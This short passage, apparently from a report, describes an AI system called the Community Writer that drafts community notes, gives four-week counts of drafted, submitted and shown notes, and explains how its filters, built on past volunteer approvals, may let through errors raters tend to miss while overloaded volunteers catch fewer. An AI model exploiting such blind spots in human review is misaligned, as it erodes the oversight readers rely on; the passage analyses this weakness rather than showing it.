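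The Community Writer needs fewer ratings from volunteers because it predicts how they would rate its drafts. In four weeks it drafted notes on 76,787 posts from the largest feed, submitted notes on 8,981 of them and had notes shown on 946. Its filters, which rely heavily on what people approved before, stopped most of the drafts before any volunteer saw them. If raters tend to overlook a certain kind of error, the filters will probably let it through too. Each volunteer also has more notes to read, so there is less chance that someone will catch the error.
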